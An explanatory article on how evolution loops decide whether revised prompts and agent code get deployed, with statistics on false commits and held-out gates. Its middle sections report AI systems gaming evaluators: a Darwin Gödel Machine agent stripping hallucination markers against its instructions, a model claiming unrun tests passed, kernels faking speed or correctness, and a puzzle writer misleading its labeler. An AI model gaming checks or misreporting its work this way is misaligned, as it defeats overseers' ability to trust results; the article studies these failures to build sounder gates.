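# Promotion gates for self-evolving prompts and agent policies

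## How an evolution loop chooses what to keep and what to deploy

An AI agent is a large language model together with the text and code that steer it: its instructions, the tools it can call, and the notes it carries from one task to the next. Many people still write and revise this text and code by hand, but an evolution loop automates the work. It proposes a change to the agent, scores the changed version on a set of tasks, keeps or drops it, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. A promotion gate is the rule for deciding whether a changed version replaces the one in use.

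The proposer, usually a language model, writes the changes. Each version it writes is a candidate, and the version now in use is the incumbent. The evaluator produces the score. It can be a test suite, a comparison with known answers, a second language model acting as judge, or some mixture of these.

### What changes and what stays fixed

The loops discussed here change only the deployed text and code and leave the model's weights fixed. One practical reason is that many companies rent their models and could not retrain them. Weng (2026) notes in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that "self-improvement" can mean a model rewriting its own weights or, more broadly, improving the training pipeline and the deployment system around it.

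Loops rewrite four kinds of material, including system prompts, memory and skills. A system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes every user's request. Memory stores notes from earlier tasks. *SkillAdam* (2026) uses Anthropic's definition of skills as modular packages of instructions and supporting resources. Skills sit outside the model's weights, so the same package works in any compatible agent. The border between memory and skills is not sharp, but *Evo-Harness* (2026) treats memory as a passive store of information and a skill as an encoding of how to do something.

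The remaining sort is agent code, which engineers often call the "harness". *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) uses that word for everything around the model, from prompts and tools to sandboxes and recovery paths. A separate project, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. *SIA* cautions that harness edits mostly repair supporting code, such as parsing and retries, and rarely supply reasoning about the subject that the model lacked.

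By 2026, these loops were running in commercial products. The project page of GEPA, an open-source prompt optimizer, lists more than fifty production uses, including at Shopify, Databricks, Dropbox and OpenAI. The count is the project's own, but several cases have public descriptions. According to GEPA's *use cases*, Databricks applies the optimizer to the part of its data agent that finds the right tables for a question. Decagon's *optimizing gepa for production* describes tuning a model that makes structured judgments about conversations. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes how the software company Warp turned user feedback into a self-improvement loop. In August 2026, Karten, Zhang and Thomas released an open-source coding harness with *Prime Agent*, arguing that prompts, skills and memory should not stay as their designers first set them.

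### From evolving prompts to evolving agents

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is one of two papers from that September that set the pattern for evolution loops. It starts with a population of N prompts, some written by people and some by a model. In its genetic-algorithm version, a language model combines two parent prompts and then alters the result. Each round produces N new prompts and keeps the N of the combined 2N that score highest on a development set. After the last round, the method outputs the highest-scoring prompt.

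*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) selects prompts by tournament. It draws two members of the population, compares their scores on random batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to alter prompts. One evolved prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". It scored 83.9% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while a rival optimizer's prompt that looked much more sensible scored 80.2%.

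GEPA followed in July 2025 and mainly added a step in which a model reads what went wrong before rewriting anything. Researchers meanwhile moved from evolving prompts to evolving whole agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 evolves coding agents that modify their own code, and *SIA* places Meta-Harness and Hyperagents, both from 2026, in the same line of work. The selection method changed much less, and these systems still keep versions based on their measured scores.

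### The GEPA procedure, step by step

For example, an online shop might have a support agent that handles refund requests. The agent's two-line prompt instructs it to be polite and to allow refunds within 30 days. The shop has a few hundred past conversations for which staff have recorded the right outcome. It splits them into a training set, which the proposer may read, and a validation set that is hidden from the proposer.

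Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, specify the loop as follows.

1. The candidate pool starts with one member, the two-line prompt, and GEPA scores it on every validation case.
2. GEPA selects a candidate from the pool and runs the agent with it on a minibatch, a small random draw from the training set. The experiments used minibatches of three tasks.
3. A reflection model receives the current prompt, the full transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the evaluator. It works out what caused the failures and writes a revised prompt. For the shop, it might see that the agent turned away a customer whose parcel arrived broken on day 40, read in the feedback that damaged goods are exempt from the time limit, and add that rule.
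4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score has not risen, the revision goes no further.
5. If the average has risen, the revision joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
6. GEPA draws the next candidate to revise from those that are best on at least one validation case, and returns to step 2.
7. When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

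Step 6 is unusual. Suppose the pool holds three refund prompts and the validation set has four conversations, each scored 1 for the right outcome and 0 for the wrong one.

| | Damaged parcel | Gift, no receipt | Late return | Double charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Prompt C ties for best on the gift case, but GEPA excludes it from selection because A does at least as well on every conversation and better on at least one. A is among the best on three conversations and B on two, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average score would never build on B, the only prompt that handles a double charge.

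Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3 8B. The starting prompts scored 48.84 on average. The average rose to 54.89 when the loop always revised the best candidate, to 53.95 when it kept the top four, and to 61.28 when it sampled as in step 6.

GEPA's evolved prompts are very different from the seed prompts. In a system that answers questions by searching several documents, the seed prompt was a single sentence asking for a query. The evolved prompt is a page of instructions with worked examples, including advice to search for the wider region when the first document covers only a parish. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the whole system's score on the benchmark for this task rose from 38.00 to 69.00. GEPA uses most of its runs for validation, which only ranks candidates and gives the reflection model no feedback.

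### The greedy rule

Step 4 is an instance of the simplest way to accept a change. Write c for the current version, c′ for the candidate, and ŝ(c) for the share of the n test cases in a set D that c gets right. The greedy rule is then:

accept c′ if and only if ŝ(c′) > ŝ(c)

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy rule near-universal in self-evolving agents. The goal is to raise s(c), the true accuracy over all the cases the agent will ever meet, but the rule relies on ŝ(c), an estimate of s(c) from a sample. The estimate depends on chance as well as true accuracy, so the rule will sometimes accept a false commit, a change that brings no true improvement.

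Luck can easily affect a comparison on only three tasks. If a parent and its revision each had a 70% chance of success on any task, independently, the revision would still score strictly higher about a third of the time. Whether this is a problem depends on what the comparison is used to decide.

### Keeping, choosing and deploying

Papers on evolution loops tend to fold three decisions into one word, such as "accept", "select" or "commit".

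Keeping a candidate in the search means judging it worth exploring further. In the refund case, prompt B stays in the pool at this step despite its poor average. A mistake here usually only wastes some computation, so designers can be lenient. Promptbreeder, for example, adds each altered copy to the population before scoring it.

Choosing the winner means naming one candidate as the search's result. The shop's loop might finish with twenty prompts and return the one with the highest validation average. But the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good that candidate is. If all twenty prompts truly resolved 80% of conversations, and only chance separated their scores on 100 validation cases, the best of them would typically score about 87%. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies selection among pools of 100 candidate skills, accounts for this by plotting a second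 curve beside each measured gain to show the rise that would appear if all 100 skills were equally good. It also frames progress as requiring both proposals that contain true improvements and selection that can identify them.

Deploying the winning candidate lets it act on real customers' money. Deciding whether to deploy it means comparing it with the incumbent, including on things the score may not have covered, such as fraud, legal wording or the cost of each conversation. GEPA returns a prompt but has no step for making this decision.

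A search's winner can be worse than the version it would replace. In Agrawal and colleagues' results on IFBench, a test of obeying precise output constraints, Qwen3 8B scored 36.90 with the starting prompt and 28.23 with the prompt returned by a GEPA variant that merges separately evolved candidates. The starting prompt is in the candidate pool from the beginning, so the returned prompt must have at least matched it on the validation set. But the test set consists of kinds of constraint that the training and validation data lack. Deploying the returned prompt would therefore have been a mistake, even though selection by validation average worked as designed.

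The simplest loops use a single comparison to decide what to keep and what to deploy. The agent in ZayxShawn's experiments has one system prompt, and each accepted edit becomes both the starting point for the next round and the prompt the agent runs on. The greedy rule is therefore also the promotion gate, so an edit that passes by luck is deployed immediately, though keeping it in a search pool would be harmless.

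Dropbox decided what to keep separately from what to deploy, and limited what the search could propose based on the risk of deployment. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a model that rates how well a document answers a query, from 1 to 5. The evaluator measures the model's disagreement with human ratings, where 0 is perfect, and counts unreadable output as fully wrong. When the team moved the job to a cheaper model, it let GEPA rewrite the whole prompt, and the disagreement fell from 8.83 to 4.86. The team considered full rewrites too risky for the judge already in production, which several other systems depended on. For that judge, people wrote short explanations of its errors, the team condensed these into one-line rules, and the optimizer could only choose which rules to add.

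### Terms for what a gate examines

A held-out set consists of test cases that the proposer never sees. The Dropbox engineers learned why one is needed when, in early runs, the optimizer copied usernames and phrases from the training examples into the prompt, which raised the score on those examples but not on others. GEPA's validation set is held out in this sense because the reflection model never reads it. But its scores guide the search in every round, so it is a less independent test than a set used only for the final decision.

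Replay means running a candidate on recorded cases and comparing its results with the incumbent's. It reveals regressions, which are cases the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong. Suppose the shop's incumbent resolves 80 of 100 recorded conversations and the candidate resolves 84. The candidate may have fixed four and broken none, or fixed thirteen and broken nine. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the candidate fails nine customers whom the incumbent helped.

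Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task better. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a behavior only if it raises the measured reward and lowers the true reward, the one the designers would be content to see maximized. If the shop's evaluator were a language model grading how satisfied each customer sounds, a prompt that approved every refund would score highly. More test conversations would not expose the problem, because the prompt would score highly on those too. Evolutionary search has many times produced solutions that exploit flaws in the evaluator in this way.

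### Five views of the gate

Researchers and engineers disagree about how to decide whether the search's winning candidate should be deployed. Some would promote it if it scores better on held-out cases, which the proposer never saw. Others require enough statistical evidence to keep the chance of a false commit below a stated level. Those who favor replay would run the candidate on recorded cases and block it if it breaks anything that already worked. Others write fixed rules in advance that a candidate must pass, whatever score the judge gives it. Some also think a person should read and approve the changed text or code before it goes live.

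## How evolutionary search has exploited its evaluators

Several of these gates rely on a score, and selecting on a score has long produced candidates that score well without doing the task. Much of the evidence for this predates language models. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures for first-hand accounts of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Many of these concern fitness functions, the formulas that score candidates. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected.

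### Falling towers, empty lists and organisms that played dead

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network controlling their joints. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, and he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which turned the potential energy of their height into speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by giving each body time to settle before scoring began, so that falling no longer raised the score.

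A fitness function that has been corrected to stop one exploit can still be exploited in another way. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the maximum height their center of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then switched to scoring how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and the scores of some tall creatures improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that instead of jumping, a long pole with a heavy head kicked off, tipped over and swung its foot into the air.

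GenProg repairs programs by evolution, and its fitness function is the number of tests that a repaired program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with files that held the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave every candidate a perfect score. The researchers dealt with such cases by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding particular behaviors.

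Charles Ofria's experiment is the closest of these to a promotion gate. He was studying how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he wanted to exclude mutations that made an organism copy itself faster. At every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test despite copying faster outside it.

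Ofria first gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could still copy themselves faster than their ancestors in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main population, instead of in a separate test, and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

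These stories show that mutation and selection can produce exploits even when the candidates have no intelligence, and that reading the scores is a poor way to discover them. Because the collection contains only the most striking cases, it cannot be used to estimate how often exploits occur.

### Language models as proposers and judges

Although language models have absorbed a great deal about what people mean by a request, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that large pretrained models make the old failures worse, because the search can now exploit meanings and social expectations as well as bugs. They draw on 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented through accounts from the researchers involved.

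In one of their cases, the Rainbow Teaming project evolved prompts to make a target language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find its weaknesses. A prompt's fitness was the probability, according to a classifier, that the target's response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the evolved prompts became so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that did not work.

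The team replaced the classifier with a judge that makes comparisons instead of assigning a score. Samvelyan reports that this judge was less vulnerable to this type of reward hacking, but gives no measurements. This may be because a comparison gives the search no single number to push to an extreme. The judge can still have consistent biases, which a long enough search could exploit.

Another project, ACES, aimed to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. One model wrote the puzzles, and a second labeled the skills each one required. In a run that started from only three puzzles, the first model began to write simple code under comments claiming that the code needed advanced techniques. The labeler copied these claims, so the archive appeared to fill with varied, difficult puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeler only the code,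 since a judge is easier to fool when it also reads a candidate's description of itself.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, had a failure similar to GenProg's deleted files. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, recalls a program that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

A stronger search can also exploit an evaluator that a weaker one left intact, so a clean record against an older proposer is weak evidence that an evaluator will hold up against a newer one. Researchers trained an agent on NetHack, a dungeon game, using rewards based partly on a language model's judgments of progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold,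 which causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted that as arrival. Earlier algorithms had worked in the same environment without finding this exploit.

A 2024 test of Claude 3 Opus offers a loose parallel to Ofria's organisms. The test measured whether the model could find one sentence in a mass of documents, and the model's response included a remark that somebody might have inserted the sentence to check its attention. The model did not exploit the test, but a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each.

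### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit their own code, so they have more ways to interfere with their evaluator than a prompt has. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the loop was meant to fix a fault in the agents. When its context grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one transcript, it reported that six unit tests had passed, though it had run none.

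To measure this fault, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three coding tasks and could earn up to 1 point on each for a log without hallucinated tool use. If the log was clean, the agent could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. The highest possible average was therefore 2.0.

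In the 150-iteration run, Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications, the second of which removed the markers. The checker relied on these markers to detect hallucinations, so it reported none, although the underlying fault remained. The new code carried the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a hurried reviewer could take for routine tidying. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers.

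Sakana AI's own summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, confirms the instruction and says the team caught the change because the archive records every modification. It also counts the invented test results as reward hacking, whereas the paper treats them as the problem to fix and uses "objective hacking" only for the removal of the markers.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but agent 114 still got around a check it could not read. This case comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish how often such hacking occurs. It does show that the greedy rule would have replaced agent 96 with agent 114.

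### The CUDA Engineer's speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. The evaluator checked that each kernel gave the right output and then timed it. Sakana AI reported speedups on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median of 1.52 times the speed of the standard code and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations.

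According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user soon examined some of the kernels and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check. The company acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), explaining that a memory flaw in the test code had let some kernels avoid the check.

That description fits a known bug in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels on the same benchmark, explains that the test code ran the reference program first and the candidate kernel straight after it. The candidate's output could then occupy memory that still held the reference's correct output. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass, because the rest was already there. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*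 lists kernels that do nothing among the exploits the lab has commonly seen. Such kernels are very fast, so a search for speed will strongly favor them once one passes. The *Kevin* team fixed the test by running the candidate before the reference.

Sakana AI researchers later measured how much such loopholes could inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the loop on 200 KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed verification with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. One false speedup of 100 times adds about 0.5 to an average over 200 tasks, so very few are enough to distort it. The figures come from a different run and cannot correct the original median, but they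 suggest that such a search finds real improvements alongside false ones. Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that tests each kernel from several starting states, on more than one input configuration, and with several timing methods.

Kernel writing also provides a count of exploits against all submissions, which collections of anecdotes lack. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of kernels from real workloads, flagged and rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to compute in lower precision and convert the result back before the check. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions with ones that reported false times, and 100 moved work onto a queue that the timer did not measure. In 67 cases, the kernel stored the right answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timing.

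The rate of one submission in seven leaves out any exploit that escaped detection. It is high enough to take seriously, though it may be specific to this kind of work, where the score is a running time and the candidate is code that runs beside the timer. A prompt for a support agent has fewer ways to reach its evaluator.

### True reward and measured reward

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) formalizes the structure that all these cases share. Let x be an input, such as a customer's message, and y the system's output. The true reward R(x, y) measures how well the output does the intended task, and the measured reward R̂(x, y) is the evaluator's score. J and Ĵ are the averages of R and R̂ over the inputs the system receives. The designers want to raise J, but the loop can only measure Ĵ. A change that raises Ĵ while J falls is a clear sign of trouble, but an exploit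 may also raise Ĵ and leave J unchanged.

The evaluator's error is the difference between the two rewards:

e(x, y) = R̂(x, y) − R(x, y)

A candidate can raise its score by increasing either R or e, and a rule based only on R̂ cannot distinguish the two. An evaluator that scored every output 0.2 too high would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. The error becomes a problem when it is larger for some behaviors than for others and the search can reach those behaviors.

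Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against R̂. Training changes the model's weights. Selection leaves the weights unchanged, draws several outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Prompt optimization changes the instructions, examples or memory that the model reads on later inputs. Selection is the easiest to work through with numbers, and Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs.

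| Output | Share of draws | True reward R | Measured reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The evaluator is nearly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Let Fᵢ be the total share of draws that score no higher than output i. The chance that the best of n draws is output i is the chance that every draw scores at or below i, minus the chance that every draw scores below it:

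P(best of n is i) = Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ

This gives the following averages for the output that selection returns.

| Number of draws n | Average R̂ | Average R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection improves the true result up to about eight draws, because the extra draws mostly turn up output c, which has the best true result. Beyond that, they increasingly turn up d and e. The score in the middle column keeps rising and is close to perfect at 100 draws, but by then the selected output is worse on average than a single random draw.

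In this example, the model produces each output at a fixed rate, the evaluator scores the outputs, and the rule selects the highest score, all without any intent to cheat. Sims's falling towers also arose without such intent. An evolution loop that generates many candidates and keeps the highest scorers works similarly, and more rounds give it more chances to find a rare exploit. A capable proposer can speed this up, because reading feedback can make it more likely to propose the exploit. That may be why the Darwin Gödel Machine hacked its objective more often when the checks were visible.

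An exploit spreads further when a prompt optimizer writes it into the prompt than when selection picks a single bad output. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so the damage is limited to that answer, whereas the model reads the prompt on every input. Suppose one in two hundred replies from the shop's support agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way, and the judge scores the reply highly because the customer leaves happy. That reply alone misleads one person. If the reflection model turns the high-scoring reply into a rule, the agent will make the same false promise to every later customer with a similar complaint, and later revisions will build on the prompt that contains it.

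Text has an advantage over weights because people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. Wahi cautions that a readable instruction can still have unpredictable effects. A line that looks like advice on style may work by matching the judge's preferences, as when a prompt in one production loop came to include vocabulary its judge preferred.

### Why distance from the starting prompt does not measure the danger

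Designers cannot tell how dangerous a change is from how close a candidate stays to its starting prompt, whether they measure closeness in text or in behavior. Limiting candidates to small changes therefore doesn't ensure that the risks are small.

The number of edited words is a poor predictor of how much an agent's behavior will change. Adding one sentence can alter far more of its answers than adding a page of examples. Agent 114 defeated its evaluator by rewriting a few lines of logging code.

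A better measure compares the outputs themselves, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the new system produces every output with the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Researchers who train model weights often penalize this divergence to keep the trained model near the original. But Wahi shows with a small counterexample that a larger divergence does not necessarily mean a larger exploit.

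Suppose there are three possible outputs, all truly worth 0, and the evaluator wrongly gives the second one a score of 1. The starting prompt produces each output a third of the time, so its average score is 0.33. One revised prompt produces them 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. Its divergence from the starting prompt is 0.280, and its average score falls to 0.15. Another produces them 33%, 40% and 27% of the time. Its divergence is 0.013, and its average score rises to 0.40, entirely because of the evaluator's error. The first revision diverges about twenty times as much as the second but makes the exploit rarer, and the greedy rule would accept the second.

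Distance does give a ceiling. Let g be the average error Ĵ − J, let d be the divergence between the new system and the old, and suppose the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M. Then:

|g(new) − g(old)| ≤ M √(d/2)

With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.013, the average error can change by at most about 0.08. A designer who actually controls the divergence can therefore limit how much error one change adds. The formula does not show whether the error rises or falls, and it does not limit errors that were already large.

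Wahi illustrates that last problem by scoring the same five outputs with a different faulty evaluator, which gives 0.90 to output a, the worthless answer. Even a search that can adjust the outputs only in a narrow, fixed way raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.87, while the true average falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The search doesn't need to find a rare exploit, because the starting model already gives that worthless answer half the time.

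Limits on edits are still useful because a short patch is easier to review than a rewritten page. But they do not control divergence, so the ceiling above does not apply to them. A limit on each round also does little to restrict the total, since three edits a round can add up to thirty in ten rounds. Wahi recommends recording the cumulative change and, where possible, using a separate set of inputs to measure how far behavior has drifted.

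## The case for a held-out score, and its limits

A gate can ignore how far a candidate has moved and use only its performance. The most common rule promotes a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent on cases the proposer has never seen. Copied details, like the usernames in Dropbox's early prompts, don't help on new cases, so a higher score on them suggests that the agent has learned something general. The rule doesn't require a theory of why a change works, which is useful when the change is a page of text that a model wrote. It requires one more run per test case, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A strict statistical test rejects many real but small improvements, whereas this rule gives most of them at least roughly even odds of promotion.

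### Evidence that the gate helps

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, argue that the reliability of an evolution loop depends more on the gate that commits changes than on what the loop evolves. Their system, RSEA, begins every task with a short evolved text containing a strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. The underlying agent is ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

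In each generation, the agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and the same model reads the attempts and rewrites the text. RSEA then scores the rewrite on separate validation tasks. If the rewrite does at least as well as the current working text, the next generation starts from it. The rewrite becomes the text to deploy only if it strictly beats the best validation score so far, which starts as the score of the agent with no added text. The search can therefore continue from a rewrite that doesn't qualify for deployment. If no rewrite beats the bare agent, RSEA returns an empty text and the user gets ordinary ReAct.

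On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, RSEA raised the success rate from 64.6% to 69.3%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so RSEA fell back to the empty text. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it works and has no held-out check, did slightly better than RSEA on ALFWorld, at 70.7%, but scored 0.14 on WebShop, against 0.43 for the bare agent. RSEA did not score significantly below the bare agent on any of the four benchmarks.

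This evidence for the gate is weaker than it looks. RSEA did score lower than the bare agent on two benchmarks, by one task each time (4 against 5 out of 30, and 24 against 25 out of 60), and samples that small can't rule out a moderate loss. Dynamic Cheatsheet differs from RSEA in more than its lack of a gate. Agent Workflow Memory, which also commits its notes without a held-out check, scored highest on WebShop. Nguyen and colleagues also ran RSEA on ALFWorld without the held-out set, so that the loop selected on its own practice tasks. That version scored 100% on the practice tasks and 66.7% on the test, compared with 67.3% on the test for the gated version. The practice score did not predict the test score, but the gate improved the test score by only 0.6 percentage points.

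*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result from software operations. It presents OpsHarness, which helps a general-purpose agent find the cause of failures in large computer systems. After each batch of diagnoses, a model proposes changes to the agent's notes and tools. A proposal must first improve accuracy or cost on the cases that prompted it, without making the other materially worse. It must then do no worse on a separate set of cases. Huang and colleagues ran three versions through 12 batches with four models. In the last batch, the full system found the right cause 83% of the time, compared with 43% for a version that never evolved and 33% for one that skipped the separate set.

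The ungated version did worse than no evolution, and one change helps explain why. After several failures on network faults, the proposer told the agent to give more weight to network anomalies. This helped on the cases it had just seen, but in the next batch the agent misdiagnosed processor and memory faults as network faults, though it had previously diagnosed them correctly. In the full system, the gate rejected 37% of proposals.

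*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a looser gate. Its agent writes scripts for chip-design software whose functions have little documentation, and the loop collects notes from the agent's past attempts. After each round, the gate restores the previous notes if the pass rate on 20 validation tasks has fallen by more than five points. Each score below is an average over five runs.

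| Notes in use | Validation, 20 tasks | Test, 40 tasks | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 66.0% | |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 78.0% | accept |
| Round 2 | 88.0% | 80.0% | accept |
| Round 3 | 80.0% | 75.5% | reject |

The final notes did slightly better than a set written by a senior engineer, which scored 77.5% on the test. Scores on both the validation and test sets fell in round 3, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the loop had begun to overfit. The validation fall is about four times the standard error from run-to-run variation, although it amounts to fewer than two tasks. The test fall is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it adds little confirmation. Rejecting round 3 was still sensible, because the round 2 notes had scored higher.

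The five-point allowance can let losses accumulate. The gate compares each round only with the one before, so three successive rounds could each lose four points and pass, leaving the agent 12 points worse. RSEA avoids this by comparing every rewrite with the best score so far.

### The best of a hundred equal candidates

The winner of a search tends to look better than it is, as with the twenty equal refund prompts, and scoring on held-out cases doesn't prevent this. Suppose m candidates all have the same true accuracy p, and the loop scores each one on n held-out cases. If their scores vary independently, the winner's score will exceed p by about:

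z(m) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error of one score. The factor z(m) is the average value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.5 for 100 draws. With p = 0.7 and 40 cases, the standard error is 7.2 points, so the best of 100 equally good candidates looks about 18 points better than it is. With 400 cases, it looks about 6 points better.

| Candidates, all truly 70% accurate | 40 cases | 100 cases | 400 cases |
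|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 11 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 11 points | 6 points |

The winner's excess is usually smaller than this in real loops, because candidates descended from the same prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, and luck they all share doesn't affect which one wins. But the calculation for independent candidates still shows how the excess scales. Halving it takes four times as many cases, while a longer search increases it only slowly.

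The excess does little harm if all the candidates are as good as the incumbent, but it is dangerous if they are worse. Suppose the incumbent is right 75% of the time and the loop produces 100 candidates that are each right 70% of the time. On 40 cases, the highest-scoring candidate will score about 88%, so the rule will usually replace the incumbent with a worse agent.

Requiring a strict improvement, as RSEA does, doesn't remove this effect. If a loop tries nine rewrites that are exactly as good as the bare agent, each of the ten versions is equally likely to get the top score, apart from ties, so the loop will return the bare agent only about one time in ten. A version that wins by luck also sets an inflated top score, which a later and truly better rewrite may fail to beat. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the validation set and, when that set is small, may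 not hold on every test sample.

Scores also vary when the agent and the cases stay the same. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a control that goes through every round of an evolution loop but changes nothing. The gate compares one run of the current agent on 20 validation tasks with one run of the proposed agent, so in the control it compares two runs of an identical agent. With the model GLM 5.3 on office tasks, the first run in one round scored 55% and the second scored 30%. In two other rounds, the score fell from 60% to 45% and from 45% to 40%. If the 55% and 30% had come in the opposite order, the gate would have shown a 25-point gain even though nothing had changed. The researchers had set the model's sampling temperature to zero, which is supposed to make its output repeatable, but the output of models served over the internet still varies.

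Li and colleagues recommend scoring the unchanged agent several times and comparing any gain with the range of those scores. On 40 reserved coding tasks, the score of an unchanged agent running on DeepSeek v4 Pro varied by 5 to 12.5 points over four passes, depending on the run. They subtracted the unchanged agent's gain from each evolved agent's gain. Seven of the nine differences with DeepSeek exceeded the unchanged agent's range, but only two did with GLM and one with MiniMax M2.5. The DeepSeek differences were partly due to chance, because the unchanged agent's score happened to fall in all three runs, and each decline enlarged the difference.

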